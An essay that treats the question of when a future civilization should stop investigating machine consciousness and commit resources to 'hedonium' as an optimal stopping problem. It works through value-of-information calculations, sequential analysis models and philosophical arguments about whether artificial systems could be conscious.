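# When to stop deliberating about optimized experience if consciousness may never be understood

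## What is being decided, and why might anyone wait?

Hedonium is matter arranged to produce as much positive experience as possible per unit of resource. The idea comes from hedonistic utilitarianism, which counts pleasure as the only good and suffering as the only evil. A civilization with very advanced technology might be able to make hedonium on the scale of planets or stars. It would first want to know whether hedonium would feel anything, but it might never find out, since nobody understands how matter gives rise to experience. It would then have to decide how long to keep investigating before committing its resources. In decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, this is an optimal stopping problem. Each further round of gathering information uses time or resources, and at some point it is better to stop and act.

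Carl Shulman coined the word "hedonium" in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012). He argued that life on Earth produces far less pleasure and pain than the available energy could support. The Sun gives off several orders of magnitude more energy than all life on Earth uses, and efficient computers could run emulations of animal nervous systems on far less energy than the animals need. A designer could then reduce the software to the features that yield the most pleasure. The result would be hedonium, and Shulman called its counterpart, optimized for pain, dolorium. On his reckoning, a hedonistic utilitarian can approximate the value of a colonized galaxy as the quantity of hedonium times its pleasure per joule, minus the quantity of dolorium times its pain per joule. He considered human and animal lives on Earth too small a term to matter.

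You don't have to be a hedonist to take the prospect seriously. In *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith rejects a popular argument for hedonism and says he is not a hedonist. But he thinks it foolish to picture optimal pleasure as a rat on a heroin drip, and describes it instead as "something of sublimity and energy and boundlessness". Anyone who gives such experience some weight has a reason to care whether hedonium would have it.

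### A bet on a theory of consciousness

Whoever builds hedonium has to choose what to leave out. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) imagined how an AI with hedonism as its final goal might make that choice. The AI would drop every mental faculty that isn't necessary for pleasure, perhaps keeping the reward circuitry and discarding memory, sensory perception, executive function and language. It might simulate minds coarsely, without the lower-level neuronal processes. It might also replace frequently repeated computations with a lookup table (a stored list of answers), or let many minds share most of the machinery they run on. The AI would take only those shortcuts that do no harm "according to its definition of pleasure", but that definition may be wrong.

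A lookup table, which retrieves stored answers, gives the same output as a program that computes them. Replacing the program with the table loses nothing if consciousness depends only on inputs and outputs, but it may remove the feeling if consciousness depends on the computation. Coarse simulation is harmless only if experience does not depend on the fine detail of neurons. If twenty minds share nearly all their hardware, someone has to decide whether that counts as twenty pleasures or one. Making hedonium more efficient in these ways also makes it less like a living brain, the kind of system whose capacity for pleasure hardly anyone doubts.

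The theory has to be right about computers, too. Shulman's essay assumes that software can be conscious. David Pearce, a philosopher whose views Carlsmith calls quite non-standard, holds that classical computers cannot be, because they cannot solve the binding problem (how separate pieces of information come together in one unified experience). If Pearce is right, a galaxy of computed hedonium would have almost no value. Conversion, the irreversible turning of resources into hedonium, is therefore a bet, because the machinery could run exactly as designed for billions of years with nobody there to enjoy it.

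These disagreements stem from what the philosopher David Chalmers named the hard problem of consciousness, the question of why physical or functional states should be accompanied by experience at all. Even a full account of how a brain tells red from green, stores a memory and produces the words "that hurts" would leave open why any of this feels like something. William MacAskill, a philosopher who has written mostly about moral uncertainty, illustrates the problem with a robot scientist in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018). The robot has no experiences and writes what it takes to be the complete book of the world. If told that some matter has a first-person feel, it would dismiss the idea as insane. MacAskill says human beings accept the idea because each of them can tell by introspection that it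 is true. Whether anyone could ever solve the hard problem is also disputed.

Introspection is little help with hedonium, though. People judge that others are conscious partly because those others resemble them and partly because of what they say. Bostrom's stripped-down minds barely resemble people and cannot use language. Designers could add language, but a system built to report bliss might do so whether or not it felt any.

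Conversion also risks being wrong about ethics. MacAskill thinks that once technology no longer limits what people can build, a universe optimized for good experiences might look quite different from one optimized for satisfied preferences, and picking the wrong target could lose most of the possible value. The stopping problem sets this uncertainty aside by assuming that intense positive experience is worth having. It concerns only what to do when one cannot tell whether hedonium would contain such experience.

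### Three options

The civilization has three options. It can convert its resources into hedonium. It can commit them to the best irreversible use that does not depend on the disputed theory, called here the alternative use. An obvious candidate is a very large number of people living long, good lives, since the dispute is about hedonium and has little bearing on people. Or it can keep inquiring and do neither for now.

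Stopping means ending inquiry and making either of the two commitments, including the one that rejects hedonium. A civilization that gives up on the question of consciousness and fills its galaxy with ordinary happy people has also stopped. A good argument that inquiry has gone on long enough therefore doesn't establish that hedonium is the right choice, and it may still be right to end inquiry even if there is a good argument against hedonium.

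The civilization may be more or less confident in the theory that the proposed hedonium would have the intended experience. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and write it as a probability, so let *p* be the civilization's credence that this theory is true. MacAskill recommends assigning credences to the possible answers to philosophical questions generally. When asked about the foundations of ethics, he put about half his credence on the claim that nothing is good or bad, and divided the rest among several rival views.

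Evidence and argument can change a credence for as long as inquiry lasts. The credence can still change after conversion or a commitment to the alternative use, but this no longer helps, because the matter and energy are gone or committed. Waiting has value because inquiry is the only option that leaves the other two open, and one may later know better how to choose between them.

### The Long Reflection

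The best-known proposal for waiting on this scale is the Long Reflection, which the philosopher Toby Ord set out in *The Precipice* (2020) as the middle phase of a strategy for humanity. *What is existential security?*, a post made up largely of quotations from the book, lists the phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, a state in which the risk of destroying its own future is low and stays low. It then reflects, and only afterwards sets about achieving its potential. The reflection aims at a final answer to which future would be best, according to a passage quoted in *Reading List Preview* (2022). Ord allows that reason may be unable to resolve some disputes. In that case he would look for the future that best reconciles the remaining views, and an endnote considers deals in which different worldviews take different galaxies.

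MacAskill had described much the same thing two years earlier, in an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2018) published as *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*. He argues that since Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious and still defended slavery, people today are probably making comparable mistakes, and should examine their moral views carefully before spreading those mistakes to other stars. Until then, he would have society commit itself only to things that seem good on almost any moral view, such as better empirical understanding, more empathy and more cooperation.

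Estimates of how long this should take vary enormously. Ord guesses "centuries (or more)". In January 2018 MacAskill spoke of tens of thousands of years, with perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 of them; that September, in the Future of Life Institute interview, he said "a million years or something". The research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre that MacAskill helped to set up, gives "perhaps tens of thousands of years", as quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020). *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, attributes "thousands or millions of years" to the writer Wei Dai. *For A Deep Reflection*, a recent essay in favour of the idea, suggests that AI might help people make more progress in a few years than they could in a thousand unaided. It also reports that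 Ord never meant the Long Reflection as an exact proposal.

None of these numbers comes from a calculation. MacAskill gave two figures eight months apart, and they differ by a factor of up to a hundred. He supports them with a comparison to choosing a career, which deserves at least a few minutes' thought. He estimates that the Earth has between half a billion and a billion years left, so a million years would be 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of the time available, and a smaller share if we count the rest of the universe. The purpose of taking this time is to learn, and the ratio helps show only how much time is available, not how much anyone would learn.

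The proposal also has no test for when the process is finished. *Reading List Preview* is broadly sympathetic to the idea but asks how anyone could know the process was complete, even if it could work in principle. MacAskill thinks people would finish it with their credence still spread over several views and would then have to find some compromise.

Critics have doubted that the waiting could happen at all. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, objects that removing existential risk may itself require irreversible decisions, such as setting up a world government, and the economist Robin Hanson has attacked the whole idea. MacAskill himself thinks it very unlikely that events will follow his plan. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes at length, argues that keeping options open helps mainly in futures where careful and well-meaning people are in charge, which are the futures that need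 the help least. This is a fair point against treating the survival of the species as a cure for every moral uncertainty. It applies less here because the stopping problem already assumes a careful civilization, which has the power to convert and the patience to wait but must still decide how long to wait.

### A choice with numbers

Suppose conversion is worth 1 if the theory of consciousness is true and 0 if it is false, while the alternative use is worth 0.5 either way. Suppose also that the civilization's credence in the theory is 0.4. These numbers are only illustrative.

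The standard way to compare such options is by expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. MacAskill's example is a beer that is 99 per cent likely to be delicious and 1 per cent likely to be poisoned. It is irrational to drink the beer, even though it will probably be fine, because death is so much worse than a beer is good.

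| | Theory true (probability 0.4) | Theory false (probability 0.6) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert | 1 | 0 | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4 |
| Alternative use | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5 |

Someone forced to choose today would therefore take the alternative use, knowing there is a 40 per cent chance that she is giving up half of what she could have had.

Splitting the resources would be worse for her than putting them all to the alternative use. If she converts a share *x* and puts the rest to the alternative use, the expected value is 0.4*x* + 0.5(1 − *x*), or 0.5 − 0.1*x*, which falls as *x* rises. MacAskill mentions dividing resources in proportion to one's credence as a possible compromise between moral views. Here that would mean a split of 40 to 60, with an expected value of 0.46. The split is also riskier, because it yields 0.7 if the theory is true and only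 0.3 if it is false, while the alternative use yields 0.5 either way.

The verdict depends on the payoffs as much as on the credence. A hedonist who accepts Shulman's orders of magnitude would say that 0.5 is much too high for the alternative use, and any figure below 0.4 would favour conversion at the same credence. The zero may also be too high, because it assumes that failed hedonium feels nothing. A design based on a false theory might conceivably suffer, which would make conversion a worse bet than the table shows.

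The calculation also assumes that she must choose now. If she can wait a year, with some chance of learning whether the theory is true, she can keep the alternative use available during that time, and comparing 0.4 with 0.5 is no longer enough to decide what she should do.

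## How does the theory of optimal stopping say when to stop?

Suppose someone could tell her today whether the theory is true. She would convert if it were true and take the alternative use if it were false, so before hearing the answer she can expect 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Without the answer, the most she can expect is 0.5. Decision theorists call the difference, 0.2, the value of perfect information. She should give up no more than that for any inquiry into the question.

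The whole gain comes from the case in which the answer changes her choice. If the theory is false, she would have taken the alternative use anyway, so learning this gains her nothing. The value of an answer also depends on her initial credence. It is highest, at 0.25, when her credence is 0.5. In this example, that is the break-even credence, at which conversion and the alternative use have equal expected value. The value falls to zero as she approaches certainty in either direction.

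Real inquiry rarely ends in certainty. An investigation might give the right verdict 75 per cent of the time, whether the theory is true or false. She would convert after a favourable verdict, which would raise her credence from 0.4 to about 0.67, but not after an unfavourable one, which would lower it to about 0.18. The investigation is worth 0.075 to her, less than half the value of a certain answer. If it were right only 60 per cent of the time, it would be worth nothing, because even a favourable verdict would raise her credence to exactly 0.5 and give her no reason to change her choice.

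Analysts have long used this method for questions such as whether it will rain. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) extend it to what they call moral information, meaning anything that ought to change a person's credence in a fundamental moral claim, including an argument or an experience. In one of their examples, a foundation is choosing between malaria nets and a campaign to get hens out of cages. Its leader is 99 per cent sure that the hens' conditions have no moral value, but if she is wrong, the campaign would do 38 times as much good as the nets. She should be willing to spend up to 27 per cent of her budget to learn for certain whether she is right. If she thinks philosophical argument is right 90 per cent of the time, she should spend at most just under a fifth of her budget on it. At 75 per cent reliability the limit is 2.9 per cent, and at 70 per cent it is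 zero, because no conclusion the argument reached would change her decision.

The same arithmetic applies to whether hedonium feels anything, although that is not itself a moral question. The foundation example shows how sharply the value of inquiry can drop as confidence in its methods falls. These figures are also upper limits. MacAskill and colleagues describe a student who should be willing to spend sixteen years of a forty-year career on ethics if that would tell her for certain which career to choose. They add that she may learn most of what she needs in a few years, and further study may then not be worth the time.

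### Wald's problem

She learns gradually and can reconsider at every point, so she needs a rule for when to stop as well as a ceiling on what to spend. Statisticians met this problem during the Second World War, when a US Navy captain complained to Allen Wallis that the usual way of testing ordnance was wasteful. The test required a set number of rounds, but an experienced officer might see after a few hundred that the new method was obviously better or worse. Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman could not work out a rule for stopping early, so they took the problem to the statistician Abraham Wald.

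Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, described tests with a rule for deciding, after every observation, whether to accept the hypothesis, reject it or make another observation. These decisions correspond to the civilization's three options, with conversion in place of acceptance and the alternative use in place of rejection. Wald developed the theory further in his 1947 book, *Sequential Analysis*.

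The general solution came from Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*. They considered someone who pays for each observation and also pays for choosing the wrong action. At each stage she should compare two quantities, the value of the best commitment she could make now and the expected value of observing once more and then choosing well, minus the cost of the observation. If *V*(*p*) is the value of being at credence *p* with all options open, then

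*V*(*p*) = the larger of [best commitment at *p*] and [expected *V* after one more observation − its cost].

"Choosing well" includes the choice to go on observing, so *V* appears on both sides of the equation. She can solve it by working backwards. Suppose inquiry must end after ten rounds. After the tenth she takes the better commitment, so she knows the value of each possible credence at that point. From this she can work out whether the tenth round is worthwhile, then the ninth, and so on back to the present. The limit of ten can then be raised indefinitely. The statistician Herman Chernoff, in a memoir of David Blackwell, explains that this works because a decision in the distant future has a negligible effect on the expected value of the strategy today. He calls the argument essentially the origin of dynamic programming, now a standard technique for planning over many steps.

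Asking only whether the next observation would change the decision can lead to stopping too soon. A single verdict with 60 per cent reliability was worthless to her at a credence of 0.4. But two independent verdicts of that kind are together worth 0.024, because if both were favourable, they would raise her credence to 0.6 and make conversion the better choice.

The argument depends on the cost of evidence. The lecture slides *Sequential Decisions* state the basic theorem that waiting for evidence is strictly better if the evidence is free and might change the decision. She should therefore stop only when further evidence costs more than it is worth, or when no evidence she could get would change her choice. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, points out that the best final decision does not depend on the stopping rule. The same evidence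 supports the same choice whether she stops because she is following a rule or because the money runs out.

### Waiting for a breakthrough

Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2022), in *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, analyse a version of Wald's problem that is simple enough to solve by hand. They mainly study people who cannot settle on a single credence, but they begin with a benchmark case of someone who can. The world is in one of two states, and she must eventually take one of two irreversible actions. Waiting costs her *c* per unit of time. In one state, conclusive evidence arrives at a rate λ, so the chance that it arrives in any very short time *dt* is λ*dt*. In the other state, it never arrives. They compare her to a theorist trying to prove a theorem, who may fail because she is unlucky or because the theorem is false.

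In the running example, the evidence would be a proof that hedonium has the intended experience. For illustration, let λ be 0.1 and *c* be 0.01, where the unit of time could be a year or a thousand years. If the theory is true, the proof takes an average of ten units to arrive.

Each moment without a proof counts slightly against the theory, since silence is certain if the theory is false and a little less than certain if it is true. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising credences in the light of evidence, gives the rate at which her credence falls:

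*dp*/*dt* = −λ*p*(1 − *p*).

When her credence is 0.4, it falls by 0.024 per unit of time. The fall slows as her credence approaches zero, because she increasingly expects silence and so learns less from it.

Over the next moment, the chance of a breakthrough is λ*p* *dt*, and a breakthrough would raise her payoff from 0.5 to 1. Waiting reduces her payoff by *c* *dt*. She should therefore keep waiting as long as 0.5λ*p* is greater than *c*, which means as long as *p* is greater than 2*c*/λ, or 0.2. Once her credence has fallen to 0.2, more time without a breakthrough can only make waiting less worthwhile, so she should take the alternative use.

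Without a breakthrough, her credence takes about 9.8 units of time to fall from 0.4 to 0.2. The proof has a 25 per cent chance of arriving before then. Otherwise she gives up, knowing that the theory still has a one in five chance of being true. Even the best plan available to her therefore carries a 15 per cent chance, counted from the start, of abandoning a true theory. The plan's expected value is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, minus an average of about 0.084 for the time spent, which leaves 0.541. The gain over committing today is only 0.041, about a fifth of the gain from an immediate and certain answer.

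There is also an upper boundary, at a credence of about 0.66, above which she should convert at once without proof. Between 0.5 and 0.66, she would convert if she had to choose today, but she does better to look for a proof first. At the upper boundary, she would have to search for more than 20 units of time without finding a proof before giving up, and the expected loss from searching equals the expected benefit of avoiding a mistaken conversion. This boundary matters only at the outset, because once she starts searching, her credence either falls gradually or jumps to 1.

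As the penalty for waiting, *c*, rises, the two boundaries move closer together. Auster and colleagues' general formula implies that the boundaries meet at the break-even credence of 0.5 when *c* reaches 0.025. Above that value, inquiry isn't worthwhile at any credence. For someone who starts at a credence of 0.4, it stops being worthwhile when *c* reaches 0.02.

| Cost per unit of time | Credence at which she gives up | Longest wait | Chance of a breakthrough | Expected value after costs |
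|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 34.9 | 39% | 0.669 |
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 17.9 | 33% | 0.596 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 9.8 | 25% | 0.541 |
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 0 | 0% | 0.500 |

Cutting the loss from inquiry tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001, lengthens the longest wait by a factor of only about three and a half. By then, the long wait without a result is strong evidence against the theory, and a smaller loss can't offset that indefinitely.

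A lower rate of breakthroughs can be a reason to stop sooner. If λ were 0.05 instead of 0.1, with the same cost of 0.01, the lower boundary would be 0.4 and she should stop at once. In this model, a question can be so hard that it deserves no investigation at all. Some of the enormous figures for the Long Reflection may partly reflect the opposite assumption, that a harder question deserves a longer investigation.

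### Is reflection anything like sampling?

A statistician testing shells can say before firing the next one how probable each result is under each hypothesis, but nobody can do that for the next argument about consciousness. Arguments also aren't independent draws. Two of them may rest on the same intuition, so counting both may mean counting one piece of evidence twice. There is also a problem in principle. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would already have seen everything that follows from what she knows, so she could not learn from arguments as real people do.

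MacAskill and colleagues avoid part of this problem by defining moral information broadly. Their definition requires only that an argument ought to change one's credence, whatever arguments are. To forecast how much change to expect, they suggest looking at experience: how many months someone has spent on research, how often she changed her mind and how much difference it made. They note an objection from the philosopher Christian Tarsney that such changes may reflect overconfidence rather than learning. They accept that this sometimes happens, but reply that bias also makes people cling to views they should have dropped. Forecasting from experience is reasonable for someone deciding whether to read more ethics before giving to charity, but it helps less with the hard problem, where there is no record of solutions from which to estimate λ.

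A more serious difficulty is that the advice depends on whether the absence of an answer is evidence against the theory. In the breakthrough model, her credence falls from 0.4 to 0.2 only because a proof would probably have turned up by then if the theory were true. Suppose instead that a conclusive answer arrives at the same rate of 0.1 whether the theory is true or false. The absence of an answer is then no evidence either way, and her credence stays at 0.4. Each unit of time gives her a 10 per cent chance of gaining 0.2, an expected gain of 0.02, against a loss of 0.01 from waiting. Waiting is therefore worthwhile, and it remains so because nothing changes until the answer arrives, so she should never stop before then. Her starting credence, the loss from waiting and the rate at which true theories are confirmed are all the same as in the breakthrough model, but the advice changes from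 stopping after 9.8 units to waiting for the answer.

It is hard to say which version fits consciousness better. If a century of work failed to show that computers can feel, that might be because they can't, or because proofs of that sort are very hard to find even when the thing is true. The second explanation seems at least as plausible, and to that extent the steady fall in credence is unjustified. (If an answer may not exist at all, neither version fits.)

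The models also keep the payoffs fixed during inquiry. Over thousands of years, the people inquiring will be replaced by others who may want different things. Some of that change would be welcome, since the Long Reflection is partly meant to improve people's values, but some might be mere drift. Suppose her successors might make a choice that is worth nothing by her present standards, and that the loss from inquiry is the same either way. In the main example, a chance of about 6.6 per cent that this happens would cancel the whole benefit of waiting. The theory offers no way to tell whether such a change would be corruption or moral progress, so she has to judge that before she can calculate whether to wait.

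### Thinking about how long to think

The remaining objection is that solving a stopping problem is itself work. The example above has a short formula because it has two states and one kind of evidence. For a richer class of problems, in which information arrives over time, *When to Stop?* (Reches, Kalech and Stern, 2011) proves that computing the best time to decide is NP-hard, so no known method for finding it stays fast as the problem grows. The paper offers an approximation that is much faster and nearly as good. But a person still has to decide whether to use it and how long to spend on that decision. If every choice about how much to think requires another such choice, she may never start.

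Bolton and Faure-Grimaud (2005), in *Thinking Ahead*, try to include thinking in the theory by modeling it as a series of thought experiments, each of which takes one period. With some fixed probability the thinker discovers the true payoff of a risky action, and otherwise she learns nothing. The only drawback is delay, since later payoffs count for less. As in the second version above, the lack of an answer carries no information, so if one thought experiment is worth doing, she should continue until she succeeds.

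Their comparison applies to hedonium. Knowing the answer is worth 0.7 and guessing now is worth 0.5. If each period of thought succeeds with probability 0.1 and each period of delay reduces the payoff by 1 per cent, thinking is worth about 0.64 and she should think. If each period of delay reduces the payoff by 5 per cent, thinking is worth about 0.48 and she should guess. Thinking and guessing are worth the same when the reduction is about 4.4 per cent per period.

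Someone with several problems to think through usually takes them one at a time and acts as soon as she finds something good enough. Economists call this satisficing, and critics object that the standard for "good enough" is arbitrary. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud derive the standard from what she loses by delaying. They also find that she should start with the easier problems, in the hope of never having to solve the harder ones. A civilization might likewise ask first about designs that stay close to a living brain. If it became confident in one of those, it could accept less pleasure per joule and leave the question of stripped-down minds unanswered.

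They reply to the regress that when a planning problem becomes overwhelming, the thinker should act at once on her best guess and leave further thought until particular decisions arise. This is sensible for the investor in their model, because they assume that her investment is worth making whatever she later discovers, and she can still think after making it. Conversion is different because whether it is worth making depends on what further thought would reveal, and no one can keep thinking after it.

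The model also assumes that the thinker knows her chance of success in each period and that there is an answer to find. An investor can estimate her chance from experience with similar projects, and she knows there is an answer because the project will eventually pay something. A civilization wondering whether hedonium feels anything has no similar projects to learn from, and it could convert a whole galaxy into hedonium without ever finding out.

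## Could questions about consciousness ever be settled?

So far, *p* has stood for the credence that hedonium would have the intended experience. This requires that the hedonium be conscious, that its experience be pleasant, that the pleasure be about as intense as the designers intended, and that about as many subjects feel it as they counted. Someone could be certain that a machine was conscious and still have no idea whether its experience was pleasant.

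Suppose, for illustration, that the person deciding thinks hedonium is 80 per cent likely to be conscious, and that each further condition is 80 per cent likely to hold if the ones before it do. Her credence in the whole package is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41, close to the figure in the running example. If she learned for certain that hedonium was conscious, her credence would rise only to 0.51, just past the break-even credence of 0.5. (Treating intensity and number as yes-or-no matters is a simplification, since an error of 10 per cent would do much less harm than an error by a factor of a thousand.)

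The philosopher Tom McClelland told the University of Cambridge that self-driving cars that experienced the road in front of them would be a huge deal, but would not matter ethically unless they also had good or bad feelings about where they were going. The intensity of such feelings may be even harder to establish. Shulman's measure, pleasure per joule, requires a unit of pleasure, and nobody has one. People compare their own pleasures roughly and from memory, and Bostrom's stripped-down minds might have no memory. Counting subjects requires knowing what separates one mind from another, and studying ordinary brains helps little with that because each is in its own skull. Most researchers have concentrated on whether a machine could be conscious at all.

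### The argument for agnosticism

In *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024, published in *Mind & Language* in December 2025), McClelland argues that nobody is in a position to give a verdict on artificial consciousness. He starts from a principle he calls Evidentialism, which holds that any such verdict should rest on solid scientific evidence, not on intuition, dogma or speculation.

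His next premise is that we have no deep explanation of consciousness, meaning one that would show why certain processes come with experience. Such an explanation would tell us what to look for in a machine. Without one, we have to rely on correlations between experience and other things, and all the known correlations come from organisms.

Organisms have the right sort of information processing and the right sort of biology together. Suppose experiments showed beyond doubt that people are conscious of exactly the information that their brains broadcast widely. That result would fit the view that broadcasting is enough for consciousness and, equally well, the view that it is enough only in living cells. The two views have the same implications for every animal but different ones for computers, where there is no evidence to choose between them. McClelland calls this an "epistemic wall".

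McClelland concludes that both main camps take a leap of faith beyond the evidence, whether they think the right software would be conscious on any hardware or that consciousness needs living tissue. He believes his cat is conscious because it seems obvious, but he thinks common sense is no better a guide to AI, because it evolved when there were no artificial minds to judge. He finds animals easier to assess because they share our biology. Testing prawns for consciousness is hard, he says, but far easier than testing an AI.

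An agnostic of this kind can be soft, and expect that we will eventually find out, or hard, and think that we can never know. McClelland calls himself "hard-ish". He rejects the soft view because he sees no sign of the necessary evidence, and thinks that at best we are still an intellectual revolution away from a workable test. But he says the problem may not be insurmountable. An evidentialist seems to have to concede this, since no evidence shows that every future revolution will fail.

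The argument is stronger against verdicts than against credences. Someone can accept that the evidence doesn't settle whether hedonium would feel anything and still think some considerations favour one side. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) offers one that requires no deep explanation of consciousness. The observable universe contains about a trillion galaxies, so the Earth is probably not the only place with conscious life, and conscious aliens are unlikely to share the fine details of human neurons. Consciousness therefore probably doesn't depend on those details. This is a reason to think that consciousness can occur in more than one kind of material, though Schwitzgebel admits that it may not be possible in silicon chips.

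### Why a machine's word is no help

Building the system and asking it what it feels would not reliably show whether it feels anything. The clearest case is a functional duplicate, a machine whose parts interact exactly as the parts of a human brain do. Its reports result from those interactions, so it would report pleasure whether or not it felt any.

In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the odds on a theory after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the theory is true divided by its probability if the theory is false. A credence of 0.4 corresponds to odds of 2 to 3. A favourable verdict from the earlier investigation with 75 per cent reliability has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the odds to 2 to 1. The duplicate's report is certain whether the theory is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is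 1, and the credence stays at 0.4 however many duplicates are made.

If every future observation and argument had a likelihood ratio of 1, none could change our credence, and inquiry would have reached its learning ceiling. That could happen with credence at 0.4 or at 0.9.

David Chalmers has an argument that seems to avoid the problem. He imagines replacing a conscious person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job. Her behaviour never changes, so she never reports any loss. If consciousness needs neurons, hers must either vanish suddenly or fade. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have ended it. If it faded, she would at some point have only dim experiences while sincerely insisting that they were vivid. Chalmers finds it very hard to believe that a rational, attentive person could be so wrong about her own mind, and concludes that her experience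 would survive.

McClelland replies that the chips guarantee that her judgements about her experience stay the same, so if neurons do matter, we should expect her to be wrong in just this way. Dismissing that error as absurd begs the question, because it assumes that the right organization is enough. Schwitzgebel similarly objects that gradual replacement may be exactly the kind of situation in which introspective reports fail. He adds, following the philosopher Rosa Cao, that the chips may be impossible to make. A neuron's behaviour depends on tens of thousands of ion channels, on diffusing gases such as nitric oxide, on the blood supply and on slow changes inside the cell, so perhaps only another neuron could copy it.

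Chalmers's argument begs the question if it is meant as a proof. It still shows that anyone who thinks neurons are essential must accept that people could be sincerely and undetectably mistaken about whether they feel anything. Someone who finds that incredible has a reason to raise her credence that neurons aren't essential. But she has this reason as soon as she thinks of the case, and carrying out the operation would add nothing, because everyone already knows what the patient would say. Volunteering for it wouldn't help her decide either, since she would come out convinced that it had worked whether or not it had.

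Even a sound argument would apply only to machines organized like a human brain. It might support filling a galaxy with emulations of very happy people. But hedonium is efficient because it leaves out most of that organization, so showing that a full emulation is conscious would not show that hedonium is.

### Might the answer be beyond human understanding?

The philosopher Colin McGinn is more pessimistic than McClelland. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he argues that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that humans cannot form a concept of it. The property need not be mysterious in itself. McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property when its ways of forming concepts do not allow it to grasp that property, as a monkey's presumably do not allow it to grasp what an electron is.

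McGinn considers two ways we might find the property of the brain that produces consciousness. Introspection acquaints us with our experiences but doesn't show how they depend on the brain. Observing the brain shows us things arranged in space, and McGinn thinks no spatial arrangement would help us understand why anything is felt. Scientists can infer things they can't see, as when they arrived at the idea of molecules by imagining much smaller versions of ordinary objects, but he argues that such inferences bring in only what we need to explain the observations. Physical causes are enough to explain the physical events we observe in a brain, so we never have to bring in consciousness or the property that produces it.

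McGinn also claims that we can't form concepts of kinds of experience we have never had. Even if we could explain our own consciousness, we couldn't explain a bat's or a Martian's. This would be a particular problem for designers of hedonium, who would presumably want to create pleasures beyond any that a human brain can have.

McGinn denies that our descendants could solve the problem just by becoming more intelligent, even in a technologically advanced civilization, if they still form their concepts through perception and introspection. He allows that a very different mind might find it easy, perhaps one that thought about brains and experiences the way we think about numbers. McClelland cites another pessimist, Robert Lawrence Kuhn, who has catalogued theories of consciousness.

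Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn confuses two kinds of limit. He may have shown that people would never find the right theory intuitively satisfying, but that doesn't mean they could never state it or have good grounds for accepting it. Physicists, for example, use quantum mechanics with great success, though many say they can't picture what it describes.

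The reply is stronger here because the civilization needs only a reliable verdict on a particular design, not an understanding of consciousness. If it built one of McGinn's very different minds, it could ask that mind for the verdict alone. But it would have to know that the mind was trustworthy on this subject. It could check the mind's answers against what people report about their own experiences, and perhaps against what biologists believe about animals. A mind that passed those tests might still be wrong about machines, so the civilization would face McClelland's wall again.

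McGinn himself says that the long failure to solve the problem is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". His positive argument depends on a strong claim about how people acquire concepts, and past attempts to say in advance what humans could never understand have gone badly. He mentions one of them, John Locke's view that we would never have the true science of matter.

### How the mystery might yield

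The neuroscientist Anil Seth, whom McClelland discusses as an optimist, hopes that the hard problem will dissolve as scientists explain more of the mechanisms behind particular features of experience. The usual comparison is with life. People once thought that no arrangement of dead matter could account for living things, but biologists explained growth, reproduction and metabolism one by one, until few people felt that anything was missing. The comparison is imperfect, because growth and reproduction are things that organisms do, while the hard problem is not about what brains do. Still, people who believed in a vital force were also sure that such explanations would leave something about life unexplained.

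If Seth is right about the progress of science, its findings may weaken the case for hedonium. He suspects that consciousness depends on autopoiesis, the way living things continuously rebuild and maintain themselves. Schwitzgebel replies that nobody has explained why only such systems could be conscious. He adds that a robot that repaired itself, found its own energy and replaced its own shell might qualify anyway. Hedonium that had to maintain itself in these ways would produce less pleasure per joule than a design that didn't.

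A slower route resembles the history of the thermometer. Calibrating the first thermometer seemed to require a better one, or else a good theory of temperature, which nobody could test without a thermometer. Scientists got around this by starting with sensations of hot and cold and checking them against the expansion of fluids. They then used the fluids to correct the sensations, and later compared different fluids. Tim Bayne, Nicholas Shea and Andy McKilliam are among those who hope to study consciousness this way. They would begin with signs that go with consciousness in adult humans, such as widespread brain activity about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus. They would then extend these signs to other animals and use each sign to correct the others. If the signs converged, this would suggest that consciousness is one natural kind, like gold or water. Schwitzgebel calls a universal theory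 of consciousness "a distant hope", but his pessimism is mainly about the next five to thirty years. A civilization that can wait thousands of years has more reason to take that hope seriously.

Indicator methods can be used before anyone knows which theory of consciousness is right. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 co-authors surveyed the main scientific theories of consciousness and asked what a computer would need in order to satisfy each one. Their report lists 14 indicators, drawn from theories on which consciousness involves, for example, feedback loops in perception, a shared workspace for information or a system's monitoring of its own states. They judged that no AI system of the time was conscious, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that had the indicators. *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious* (Simon and Long, 2023) summarizes the report.

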